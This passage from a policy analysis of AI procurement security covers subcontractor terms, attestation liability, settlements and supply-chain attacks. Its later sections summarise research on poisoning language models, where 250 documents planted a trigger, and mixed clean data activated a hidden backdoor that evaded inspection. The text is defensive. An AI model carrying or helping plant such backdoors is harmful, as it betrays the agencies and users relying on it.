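The distinction makes sense for security. If a developer publishes everything, outsiders can look for poisoned data and, with enough money, repeat the training to see whether they get a similar model. If it publishes the weights alone, they can only test how the model behaves. But few developers publish their full training data, which may contain copyrighted or personal material, so most popular free models will not qualify as fully open.

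The exception also applies only to the terms a contractor must pass to its subcontractors. Suppose the example vendor's base model came from a Chinese laboratory. The laboratory has no contract with the vendor and never sees government data, so it isn't a subcontractor and wouldn't receive the terms. The vendor would be responsible for the model under its own contract. If the vendor instead paid an American company to host the same weights and process the agency's requests, it would have to pass the foreign-control terms to that company. It wouldn't have to pass on those terms if the model were fully open, but the host would still receive the clause's other duties.

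### Vetting, attestations and notice

The main contractor must use best efforts to vet and oversee its subcontractors. This is stricter than the reasonable inquiry under Section 889, which lets a company rely on information it already has. A vendor would presumably have to ask its hosting company who its owners are and where its staff work.

To show compliance, the contractor must cite the terms it passed down, its vetting record, and attestations from its subcontractors. Attestation returned to AI purchasing this way nine months after OMB dropped the government-wide form. The new attestations come from the companies behind the product and go to the main contractor, which has a commercial reason to accept them without many questions.

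The example vendor would need an attestation from the operator of its rented machines if that operator handles the agency's data. It would probably not need one from the labelling contractor, and it couldn't get one from the developer of its base model. There might therefore be no attestation from the companies that did most to shape the assistant's behaviour.

A contractor must report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours. It has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails, increases its bias or makes it perform worse. The duty to report changes partly fills a gap in the old attestation form, under which a vendor could arguably replace its model without telling anyone. If the example vendor switched to a new base model that was easier to trick, it would have to report the change, but it could do so only if it noticed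 the difference.

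## What happens when a supplier's statement is false?

A vendor that lies to an agency about its build servers or subcontractors can lose the contract. Two federal laws much older than these requirements can also apply. One makes it a crime to lie to the government, and the other lets the government recover money that companies obtained through false claims.

### The two laws

The attestation form cites 18 U.S.C. 1001, which makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter before a federal agency. Prosecutors must prove this beyond reasonable doubt, but they don't have to show that the government bought anything or lost money. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to a Toms River Online report on a New Jersey case. If the example vendor's chief executive signed the form knowing that the build servers lacked multi-factor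 authentication, the executive could be charged personally.

The False Claims Act is a civil law that Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, traces to the Civil War, when Congress wanted to deal with fraudulent contractors. The Act covers claims for payment, so a false attestation matters when an invoice follows it. A company is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim, causes someone else to submit one, or uses a false statement to get one paid. The government only has to show that this is more likely than not.

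"Knowingly" here covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as well as actual knowledge. The government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud, but an honest mistake or ordinary carelessness isn't enough.

The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could naturally influence the decision to pay. The Supreme Court called this standard "demanding" in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). If an agency knows a company is breaking a requirement and pays in full anyway, that is strong evidence the requirement wasn't material.

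A company found liable under the False Claims Act owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim of between $14,308 and $28,619 as of 2025. A vendor that bills monthly submits twelve claims a year. The court may award double damages instead of triple if the company reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it and cooperates fully.

Under the False Claims Act, private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery, usually 15% to 25% if the Justice Department takes over the case. They filed a record 1,297 such suits in fiscal year 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026). The government recovered more than $6.8 billion under the Act that year. According to Data Protection Report (2026), nine settlements worth $52 million involved cybersecurity. That is less than 1% of the total.

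### Settlements over security claims

The settlement closest to the attestation form involved Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA and agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the company sold agencies machines with vulnerable software between 2016 and 2023 and falsely claimed that the software met security standards, including NIST's. Officials also alleged that Illumina knowingly failed to build security into the software's design and development, and gave its product-security staff too little support.

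The government didn't allege that anyone had broken into the machines. According to the National Law Review, the settlement described the claims for payment as false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred". Illumina denied the allegations and said it had settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty, SC Media reported.

Most of the other recent cases concern NIST SP 800-171, a set of controls for protecting sensitive government information on a contractor's own network, rather than how a company develops the software it sells.

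| Supplier | Settlement announced | Alleged failure | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | Cybersecurity requirements in Army and Air Force contracts | $4.6 million |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | Controls on an internal development system | $8.4 million |
| Illumina | July 2025 | Insecure product software and false claims about standards | $9.8 million |
| Aero Turbine and its private equity owner | July 2025 | Cybersecurity requirements in an Air Force contract | $1.75 million |
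| LOGZONE | June 2026 | NIST SP 800-171 controls in two Navy contracts | $507,144 |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | NIST SP 800-171 controls on one network | $2.04 million |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | Unsafe cloud storage and missing security plans | $13 million |
| Johnson Controls | November 2026 | Security measures in contracts for building products and services | $5 million |

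The Raytheon case is closest to the form's statement on secure environments, because the company used the system in question for work on 29 defence contracts, according to the radio station WLS-AM. The Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* records the admissions that MORSECORP, unusually, made as part of its settlement. Policy Authority's *Cyber Settlements Put Audit Trails Under Scrutiny* reports that Johnson Controls' agreement covered more than seven years of contracts with NASA and three departments.

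Insiders uncovered several of these cases. Illumina's whistleblower was a former director, and ILC's was its former director of cybersecurity, who will receive $2.35 million. A former employee reported Honeywell and will receive $375,823, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). In each case, the whistleblower's share is 18% or 19% of the settlement.

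LOGZONE's problems came to light when the Pentagon's contract-management agency assessed the company and scored it -170 on a scale from -203 to 110, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. Companies that signed the attestation form faced no such routine assessment. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor, Signals Increased FCA Scrutiny* (2026) presents the LOGZONE case as a warning about self-assessments.

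A company can be liable without having its own government contract. Swiss Automation, a machining firm, paid $421,234 over poor protection of technical drawings for parts it supplied to defence contractors. In *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*, the Justice Department accused it of having "caused" false claims. The same theory could apply to a hosting company that gives the example vendor a false attestation under GSA's AI clause, if the vendor relies on that attestation when billing an agency.

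These settlements don't establish how a court would rule. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the government rarely litigates such cases, so judges have had few chances to test the government's arguments. A company may settle because it did wrong or because a trial would cost more.

### The SolarWinds case

In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. Part of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website that described its practices to customers, much as an attestation describes a supplier's practices to agencies.

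The judge let the claims over that document proceed because, according to Mondaq, he held that the SEC had plausibly alleged that what it said about access controls and passwords was false. He dismissed claims over other public statements as puffery, meaning they were too vague for anyone to rely on. A company that makes specific claims about its passwords therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that only professes a commitment to security. By that measure, a supplier takes a greater risk in attesting to the form's line on multi-factor authentication than to its "good-faith effort" to keep trusted supply chains.

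The two sides reached a settlement in principle in July 2025, but the SEC dropped the case that November. McGuireWoods (2025) noted that the filing didn't explain what might have changed. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that the decision was "in the exercise of its discretion" and didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Because the SEC gave up the right to bring the claims again, no court will decide in this case whether the statement was false.

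The SEC would have had difficulty proving at trial that SolarWinds deceived investors. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* points out that the company published the statement for customers nearly a year before it sold shares to the public. Brown also hadn't written the statement. These facts wouldn't help a federal contractor, because the agency that receives an attestation is its intended reader and the form names the person who signed.

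### No known case over the form or a Section 889 representation

Neither the Justice Department nor a whistleblower appears to have brought a public case over the attestation form. Illumina's alleged conduct ended six months before CISA released the final version. Some suits may still be secret, because whistleblowers file under seal and the government often investigates for years before a judge unseals the complaint. In an early case, a reseller's employee sued Cisco in 2011 over flawed video surveillance software, and Cisco settled for $8.6 million in 2019, according to Crowell & Moring's *An Opening Salvo for Cybersecurity FCA Cases* (2019). Companies began signing the form in 2024, so a suit over it that took as long might not become public until the 2030s.

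There is also no known False Claims Act case over a Section 889 representation, although Kim, in *Mind Your Due Diligence*, described the ban as an emerging source of hidden liability under the Act. Yet The Intercept (2021) found that federal agencies, including branches of the military, had bought banned Chinese cameras from American resellers whose claims of compliance often had little apparent basis.

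Prosecutors came closest in January 2024, when they charged Tamer Zakhary, the head of a camera company, with three counts of wire fraud and one of making false statements. Inside Government Contracts reports that he allegedly asked for the branding to be removed from cameras made by Hikvision and told police forces and other public bodies in New Jersey that the cameras complied with Section 889. Customers bought $35 million of equipment from his company, about $15 million of it with federal money. He allegedly lied to state and local buyers, so the case doesn't test the representation that federal contractors make. It's unclear how the case ended.

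### Proving that a hedged statement was false

The form's qualifiers help an honest signer more than a dishonest one. "To the best of my knowledge" turns a statement about the company into one about the signer's beliefs. Liability under the False Claims Act already depends on what the company knew, so the phrase adds little protection for an executive who has read a report saying the practices aren't in place. An executive who signs without asking anyone may be acting with reckless disregard.

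The government must first show that the statement was false, which is harder when it contains vague terms such as "to the greatest extent feasible". The vendor could argue that tracing its packages any further wasn't feasible. However, the Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) that a company's liability depends on what it actually believed, and a reasonable interpretation that its lawyers think of later is no defence. If the vendor's engineers had written that better records would be easy to keep, and the signer had read this, the vendor couldn't rely on the qualifier.

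Often the person who signs isn't the person who knows about a problem. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), which involved a contractor that had certified it had no conflicts of interest, the D.C. Circuit refused to let the government prove knowledge by adding together what different employees knew. At the example vendor, the chief executive might sign the form without knowing that the build servers lack multi-factor authentication, while an engineer who knows this has never heard of the form. The government would then have to show that someone was reckless or deliberately avoided finding out, for instance by signing with no internal check.

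### Does M-26-05 make a false attestation less material?

A company accused of lying on the form could now quote Vought's description of the process as "unproven" in its defence. It could also argue that full compliance wasn't essential to the sale, because agencies were allowed to keep using software whose makers admitted gaps and submitted a plan.

This defence is weaker for forms that companies signed before January 2026. At that time, M-22-18 barred agencies from using the software without an attestation or an approved alternative, which is strong evidence that the attestation influenced purchases. The alternatives required the company to admit the gap, which a company that lied had not done. M-26-05 did not remove liability for earlier false claims, and the government generally has six years to sue, sometimes up to ten.

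The evidence of materiality is more mixed for invoices sent since the withdrawal. If an agency has an old form on file and has shown no further interest in it, the vendor can plausibly argue that the form no longer affects payment. But if an agency chooses to write the form into a new contract, that choice is arguably better evidence of materiality than collecting the form was when every agency had to. No court appears to have ruled on these questions.

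### Would a calculating vendor tell the truth?

Suppose the example vendor's build servers don't meet the form's requirements, and its managers care only about money. The following figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of real costs:

- The contract pays $2 million a year for three years, in 36 monthly invoices.
- Real compliance would cost $600,000 over the three years.
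- The government's loss is 20% of the price, or $1.2 million, because it received less secure software than it paid for.
- A court would impose a penalty of $20,000 per invoice.
- The chance that anyone discovers and proves the lie is 5%.

At trial the vendor would owe three times $1.2 million plus 36 penalties, or $4.32 million. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected cost is $216,000, far below the cost of compliance. The managers would save money by lying unless the chance of discovery was above about 14%.

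| If the lie comes out | Vendor pays | Expected cost at 5% | Chance of discovery at which compliance is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement at twice the loss | $2.4 million | $120,000 | 25% |
| Trial, loss is 20% of the price | $4.32 million | $216,000 | 14% |
| Trial, loss is the full price | $18.72 million | $936,000 | 3% |

The result depends a lot on how a court measures the loss. The court might count the full price if it found that the flaw made the assistant worthless to the agency, but staff there will have used it every day for three years. Delay also benefits a vendor that lied. If the vendor paid eight years later, as in Cisco's case, and discounted future costs by 5% a year, the 14% threshold would rise to a little over 20%.

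The assumed 5% may be too low because of whistleblowers. With an 18% share, an engineer who reported the lie would receive about $430,000 even from the cheapest outcome in the table. Every engineer who works on the build servers would know the statement was false, so a vendor with a large team would take a much bigger risk than one with three programmers.

The example also leaves out legal fees, prison and debarment. Debarment would shut the vendor out of new federal contracts, which could cost a company with many government customers more than the damages. A vendor that discovers its statement was false also has some reason to come forward. The Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* describes how Aero Turbine and its owner disclosed their violations and received credit for cooperating.

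### The honest signer with an intruder

These calculations don't apply to a vendor that follows every practice on the form while foreign hackers have undetected access to its training machines, because its attestation is still true. Even if one practice had failed unnoticed, a chief executive who had checked properly before signing wouldn't have known about the failure or been reckless.

The law is fair to a vendor that doesn't know its attestation has become inaccurate, but the threat of damages can't make that vendor find an intruder it has no reason to suspect. If it later finds one, and the investigation shows that logging had stopped months earlier, the vendor knows that its attestation is no longer accurate, and it has promised to report this to the agency. If it keeps sending invoices without reporting it, it could incur the liability it had avoided until then.

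## Would these measures stop a state-backed attacker?

An honest company can have an intruder it hasn't detected, as SolarWinds did in 2020. For much of that year, its customers ran software that Russian intelligence had altered, and SolarWinds found out only because another company told it. That intrusion and four later ones are a fair test of the attestation form, SBOMs and Section 889. Only two of the five have a firm public link to a government. Extortionists were behind at least one of the others, but a state adversary could have used the same route.

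### SolarWinds

Many federal agencies use SolarWinds' Orion program to monitor their networks. Attackers got into the company's development systems and added malicious code to Orion's updates, which customers installed routinely. In April 2021 the Biden administration formally blamed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR.

The SolarWinds attackers had plenty of time. According to a timeline by TechTarget, SolarWinds concluded that the attackers had access to its development environment nine months before they did a trial run on Orion. The company had previously dated the first suspicious activity to September 2019, so the attackers had probably been inside since around the start of that year. In WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, SolarWinds' chief executive says customers downloaded the altered software between March and June 2020. The security firm FireEye discovered the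 attack in November, after detecting an intrusion into its own systems, and later told SolarWinds about the altered software.

SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received an altered update, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The attackers exploited a much smaller group of valuable targets, including federal agencies, mainly to spy on them.

It's hard to say which practice on the attestation form would have kept the SVR out, because investigators had not determined how it got in. President Biden set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021 and ordered it to start with SolarWinds, but ProPublica found that the board never did that review. So when officials wrote the form in response to the attack, no public inquiry had fully explained it.

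The form's best chance of helping against this attack would have been its requirement to log and monitor build environments, which might have exposed the attackers, who were in one for well over a year. But SolarWinds already had many of the usual security practices in place. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) reports that the SEC eventually accepted this in an agreed statement of facts. The company gave staff access according to their roles, enforced rules on password complexity, tested for vulnerabilities and had people try to break in. It may not have done these things everywhere or done them well, but its chief executive could probably have signed large parts of the form in good faith while the SVR was altering the product.

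### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of data compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project. Over the next two years, accounts that were probably fake pressed the project's volunteer maintainer to share control, and Jia Tan eventually gained the power to publish releases.

*Wolves in the Repository* (2025) dates the first malicious change to 22 January 2024 and the first release containing it to 24 February. *On the critical path to implant backdoors and the effectiveness of potential* (2024) explains that the resulting backdoor allowed the attacker to run code with full administrative privileges. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Some experts suspected a state because the operation was so patient and secretive, and one thought it resembled the SVR's work.

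Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, found the backdoor because logging in to his test machines had become slow. A login attempt that normally took 0.3 seconds was taking about 0.8 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the release. By then the malicious versions had reached mostly test editions of Linux, so there are no known victims on the scale of SolarWinds. Ubuntu's developers did delay a test release by a week to rebuild their packages.

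The form would have done little to stop the XZ attack. The project's volunteers didn't have to sign anything, and a company that used XZ in its product only had to make a good-faith effort to check it. One of the SSDF's suggested checks is to look for signs that a component's maintainers have stopped work, but XZ would have looked healthier by that test after Jia Tan arrived. *Wolves in the Repository* concludes that a malicious contributor of this kind is still hard to tell apart from an enthusiastic and honest one.

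Freund found that a crucial part of the backdoor was only in XZ's packaged release files, not in the public repository where other developers read the code. A company that built XZ straight from the repository would have avoided the backdoor, but the form doesn't require companies to do this or to compare the release files with the repository.

### LiteLLM

The next two intrusions came a week apart in March 2026, and both reached AI developers. On 24 March a hacking group known as TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets an application use models from many AI companies through one interface. The malicious versions were designed to steal passwords and other credentials from machines that installed them.

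TeamPCP had got in through Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer name three causes of the breach (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). All the steps in the build process shared one environment. The credentials for publishing releases were stored there as long-lived secrets. The build process also used Trivy without fixing an exact version, so it ran a malicious one.

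The form covers the first of these directly by requiring companies to separate and protect their development and build environments. It is vaguer about the other two. Companies must encrypt credentials only as far as is practicable, and using an unfixed version of Trivy might still be consistent with a "good-faith effort". The attackers got in through the kind of automated security tool that the form tells companies to use.

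Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main site for Python packages, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure fits the download numbers better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute would give only 68,000 installations of any version in 40 minutes. The attack might have lasted longer if the malware had worked properly. According to TechInformed, a researcher whose firm reported the attack said that a bug in the malware caused the crash that exposed it.

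One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, much as the labelling contractor does for the example vendor. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A second group of hackers, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Meta suspended its work with the company, and details of how leading models are trained may have leaked, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

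TechInformed reports that LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification, two standards under which outside auditors examine a company's controls. After the attack, LiteLLM said it would seek certification again with new independent auditors. Delve, which had reportedly handled the earlier certification, was already facing accusations about its methods, and it denies issuing fake reports. It's unclear how closely anyone had examined LiteLLM's build process, but the company hadn't separated its environments despite its certification.

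### Axios and TanStack

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending requests over the web, unrelated to the news outlet. On 31 March an attacker took over a maintainer's account and published two malicious versions, which were available for about three hours. The affected lines of the library normally get over 100 million and 83 million downloads a week. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues attribute the attack to a group linked to North Korea that mainly wants money (*North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, 2026).

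OpenAI was among those that ran a malicious version of Axios. The malicious version ran in the automated process that signs the company's Mac applications, which had access to the certificate that shows an application comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says the attacker probably failed to take the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway and required all its Mac users to update. OpenAI traced the problem to a misconfiguration. The signing process used a label that can move from one version to another instead of an exact version, and it had no minimum age for new packages.

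Six weeks later OpenAI was hit again, through another common library, TanStack. Attackers got into two employees' computers and stole some credentials from internal code repositories, which also held signing certificates for several OpenAI products. OpenAI says in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it had begun introducing stricter settings after the Axios attack, but these two computers hadn't received them yet. LiteLLM, which was unaffected, reports that the attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages in the same campaign.

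The TanStack incident shows a problem with any company-wide attestation. The signer promises that the company uses each practice consistently, but a large company takes weeks or months to roll out a new control. OpenAI had chosen a setting that would have kept the malware out, but had not yet applied it to the two machines the attackers reached.

### Which measures would have helped

The table below gives the most useful measure at each stage, on a fairly generous reading of the form.

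| Intrusion | Preventing it | Detecting it sooner | Recovering from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Unknown, because the way in is unknown | Form: monitoring of build environments | An agency's own software inventory |
| XZ Utils | Nothing the form requires | Nothing | SBOM: component name and version |
| LiteLLM | Form: separate build environments, at LiteLLM itself | Form: monitoring and audits of credentials | SBOM: component name and version |
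| Axios, at OpenAI | Nothing the form clearly requires | Form: monitoring of build environments | Form: logs of what the signing process ran |
| TanStack, at OpenAI | Nothing the form clearly requires | Form: monitoring of developers' computers | Form: logs of what left the repositories |

An SBOM wouldn't have prevented any of the five attacks. SolarWinds would have listed its own altered program as a genuine component, and the hash would have matched what customers received. CISA says that SBOMs won't resolve all supply-chain concerns. SBOMs are much more useful for cleaning up after an attack. In August 2025, more than a year after Freund's discovery, researchers at the security firm Binarly found at least 35 packaged Linux systems on a public site that still contained the XZ backdoor. Anyone with an accurate SBOM for one of those systems could have spotted the bad version in seconds.

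In the simpler case of SolarWinds, agencies received emergency directives on how to respond, as GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts. To find the affected machines, they mainly needed to know where they were running Orion. An ordinary inventory, which M-26-05 still requires, would show this without a list of Orion's components.

In three of the cases, the malicious code ran somewhere a product's SBOM doesn't normally cover. Trivy ran in LiteLLM's build system, Axios in OpenAI's signing process, and TanStack on employees' computers. An AI company's ordinary SBOM also wouldn't list Mercor just because Mercor's staff used LiteLLM. The Axios malware tried to remove the evidence from the installed package, so a later scan of that package might find nothing wrong. Larsen and colleagues advise companies to search their lockfiles as well.

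An SBOM made once a day might also miss a short attack. Suppose the example vendor built its assistant during the two and a half hours when the malicious LiteLLM was available, then rebuilt it that evening with a clean version. The daily SBOM might list only the clean version, even though the attackers would already have the vendor's credentials. The agency would do better to ask for the SBOM of every build that day.

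The simplest defence against these fast attacks is to wait. PyPI recommends that developers set their tools to ignore packages newer than a set age, such as three days, with exceptions for urgent security fixes. That delay would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM and Axios versions, because both were removed within hours. But a patient attacker can stay hidden for longer than any delay a company could tolerate. A three-day delay wouldn't have helped against SolarWinds, or against XZ, where the backdoor went unnoticed for five weeks.

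Section 889 would have made no difference to any of the five intrusions, because none of them depended on equipment from the companies it names. Its main ban addresses a different fear, that Beijing might order a Chinese manufacturer to misuse equipment already inside an American network, and has nothing to do with Russia or North Korea. The five cases don't show that the ban is useless, because any intrusion it prevented would not be there to study.

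### Stealing a model's weights

The attackers in these cases mostly wanted information or credentials. A state adversary might instead want the weights of a leading model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal them, ranging from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees. It also sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a company at that level could probably stop.

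| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
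| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company that did everything on the attestation form well would probably stop attackers at the second level and some at the third. A criminal would have to work around multi-factor authentication, separate environments and monitoring. But Nevo and colleagues also want companies to keep very few copies of the weights, limit who can reach them, harden the programs staff use to work with them, and guard against disloyal employees. The form doesn't ask for any of these steps by name. For instance, it doesn't mention vetting staff, so a company could sign it truthfully while an agent of a foreign government worked in its training team.

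Signing an attestation would not bring a company to the fifth level. Nevo and colleagues thought that this level wasn't yet achievable, and that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. In 2024, nobody knew how to build the protection that an executive would have been attesting to.

Theft is a smaller danger to the example vendor, because anyone can download its base model and a state could train a similar adapter cheaply. The danger is greatest for companies with closed frontier models, and several of these companies also sell to the government. Mercor's case shows that they can lose valuable secrets, such as training methods, without anyone accessing their weights.

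### Poisoning a model's training data

A state adversary could also try to change how a model behaves by poisoning its training data. If the developer collects that data from the public internet, the attacker can do this without breaking into any system, by publishing harmful text where the developer is likely to find it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much text it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They included in the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the finished model would produce gibberish whenever it encountered the phrase.

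The backdoor was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. In the largest model's training text, those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the total.

The finding is worrying because even one person, let alone an intelligence service, could write 250 web pages. But producing gibberish is a mild fault and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues didn't establish that the same number would work for much larger models, or for subtler faults, such as writing insecure code for one particular agency. An attacker would also have to get the documents past any filters the developer uses.

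Fine-tuning data is easier to inspect because there is less of it, but *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) suggests that inspection can mislead. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models on poisoned examples that linked a trigger to a trait. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were lists of numbers and the trait was answering in German. A model trained only on the poisoned lists never answered in German. When the researchers added clean examples of the same kind, the backdoor appeared, and it grew stronger as they added more clean examples.

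They also varied the poisoned share while keeping the total number of examples fixed. The effect was strongest at intermediate shares and almost absent when the data were all poisoned or all clean. It was also strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format. Unrelated training data weakened the effect without quite removing it. In the German experiment, removing the trigger from the poisoned examples eliminated the effect.

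Clarke and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on a simple regression model. If every example contains both the task and the trigger, the data don't show which one predicts the trait, and the model tends to link the trait to the task. The clean examples contain the same task without the trait, so only the trigger predicts the trait, and the model learns the connection the attacker wanted.

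If the example vendor suspected one worker at the labelling contractor, it could train a test model on that worker's examples alone and find nothing odd, yet the same examples could still create a backdoor once mixed with everyone else's honest work. Testing the finished assistant would be safest, but the vendor would need some idea of what the trigger was. The experiment used small models and harmless traits, so it is more a warning about how to screen data than evidence that anyone has attacked a product this way.

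| Harm | Attestation form | SBOM for AI | Section 889 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of closed weights | Hinders criminals, but leaves out much of what RAND recommends | No protection, though a hash could confirm that a leaked file is genuine | Closes one possible way in, through the named companies' equipment |
| Poisoned training data | Applies to the data only on a broad reading | Once someone finds the poison, shows which listed models used that dataset | None |
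| Weights altered before release | Access controls and monitoring, if the form covers weights | Hash exposes the change if someone recorded it beforehand | None directly |

The form is least effective against poisoned data, because the data may be poisoned at a supplier or on a public website before the company's own controls apply. NIST's SP 800-218A recommends checking data for poisoning but doesn't explain how to detect an attack like the one Clarke and colleagues describe.

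### The case that a signature still helps

Tim Mackey of Black Duck, which sells software security tools, defended attestations in SC Media's *The Trump administration’s recent OMB memo walks back important Secure-by-Design concepts*. He conceded that suppliers can game them but called them the cheapest option above trusting the supplier. He argued that attestations, together with SBOMs and plans for fixing gaps, set a minimum that any company had to meet to sell to the government.

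LiteLLM's experience supports him. Its build process had the kind of basic weakness that the form covers, and the company repaired much of it quickly once it had to. By 30 March, six days after the attack, it was publishing releases from a new system with isolated environments. A chief executive who had to sign a statement about separate environments might have asked for that work a year earlier. The best argument for making one person answerable, under legal penalty, is that it gives a senior executive a reason to ask engineers a question they can answer in an afternoon.

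The form could also speed up the response to an attack. A company that keeps logs and runs a disclosure programme, as the form requires, hears about problems sooner and can work out what it has lost. PyPI received 13 reports of the malicious LiteLLM versions through a malware-reporting button it had added in 2024, and it says these reports sped up its response.

Even imperfect practices make an attacker's work harder. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told ProPublica that in security "you almost never go from making something possible to impossible", and that you usually turn something easy into something hard. Cappos was defending a technical system for recording how software is made, not a signed form, and he believes that system could have blocked or limited the SolarWinds attack. But his point also applies to multi-factor authentication and separate build machines.

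### The case that it does not

Vought argued that the form drew effort away from real security, as did Henry Young of the Business Software Alliance. The SolarWinds and LiteLLM cases support that argument better than anything the two men cited. SolarWinds had many of the practices that a form would ask about, and the SVR still got in. LiteLLM advertised certificates from outside auditors, which should be more reliable than a company's own signature, but it still had an obvious weakness.

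A state adversary can also choose its target and keep trying. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose an agency uses 100 products, and each supplier has a 1% chance in a given year of letting in a criminal who is looking for easy victims. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. If the form led every supplier to halve its risk, that would fall to about 39%, a large improvement from some paperwork.

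Suppose a state wants to get into that one agency and is prepared to make a serious attack on all 100 suppliers, with a 10% chance of success against each. It is almost certain to get in. If the form halves that chance to 5%, the state still gets in more than 99% of the time. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the state has the resources for all of them, so they make the form look somewhat less effective than it is. Doubling the cost of each attempt could matter to a small intelligence service, but probably not to the SVR.

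An agency with a signed attestation form may also feel less need to monitor what the software does on its network. FireEye discovered the SolarWinds intrusion by noticing something wrong in its own systems, and an agency that relied on its suppliers' paperwork would have been less likely to do the same.

### Where the two sides disagree

Mackey and Vought disagree partly about facts. Mackey assumes that some suppliers improved their security so they could sign, while Vought assumes that they mostly produced paperwork. Either could be true of a given company. They also disagree about the cost of attestation, which Mackey considers low.

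The remaining disagreement is about the form's purpose. Mackey starts with criminals who look for a weakness they can exploit against many victims at once, and a minimum standard for everyone is a sensible response to them. Vought wants each agency to decide what it needs based on its own risks, which makes more sense for an agency that foreign intelligence services are actively trying to break into. Neither claims that a signed form would keep out the SVR, and President Biden didn't claim that either.

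Mackey's argument is stronger for an ordinary office assistant like the example vendor's. Its most likely attackers are groups like TeamPCP, and the form covers at least one of the weaknesses they exploited at LiteLLM. An agency buying the same assistant for intelligence analysts should expect a state to try much harder to compromise it, and could learn almost nothing from the vendor's signature about whether that state had succeeded.

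## What evidence would be stronger than a supplier's word?

The easiest way to improve on a signed statement is to ask for the records behind it. An agency could ask the example vendor for the list of people who can change its weights, or for the login records of its build servers, and have an engineer read them. This might take a few days of staff time on each side. If the records are genuine, they show that the vendor followed the practice on the days they cover. GSA's AI clause already partly takes this approach by requiring a contractor to show its record of vetting subcontractors.

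A dishonest vendor can fabricate such records just before sending them. An agency can make that harder by choosing which dates the records cover and asking for raw logs instead of summaries. Neither precaution helps if an intruder has altered the logs to hide their activity, because the vendor will hand over the altered logs in good faith.

### Outside assessment

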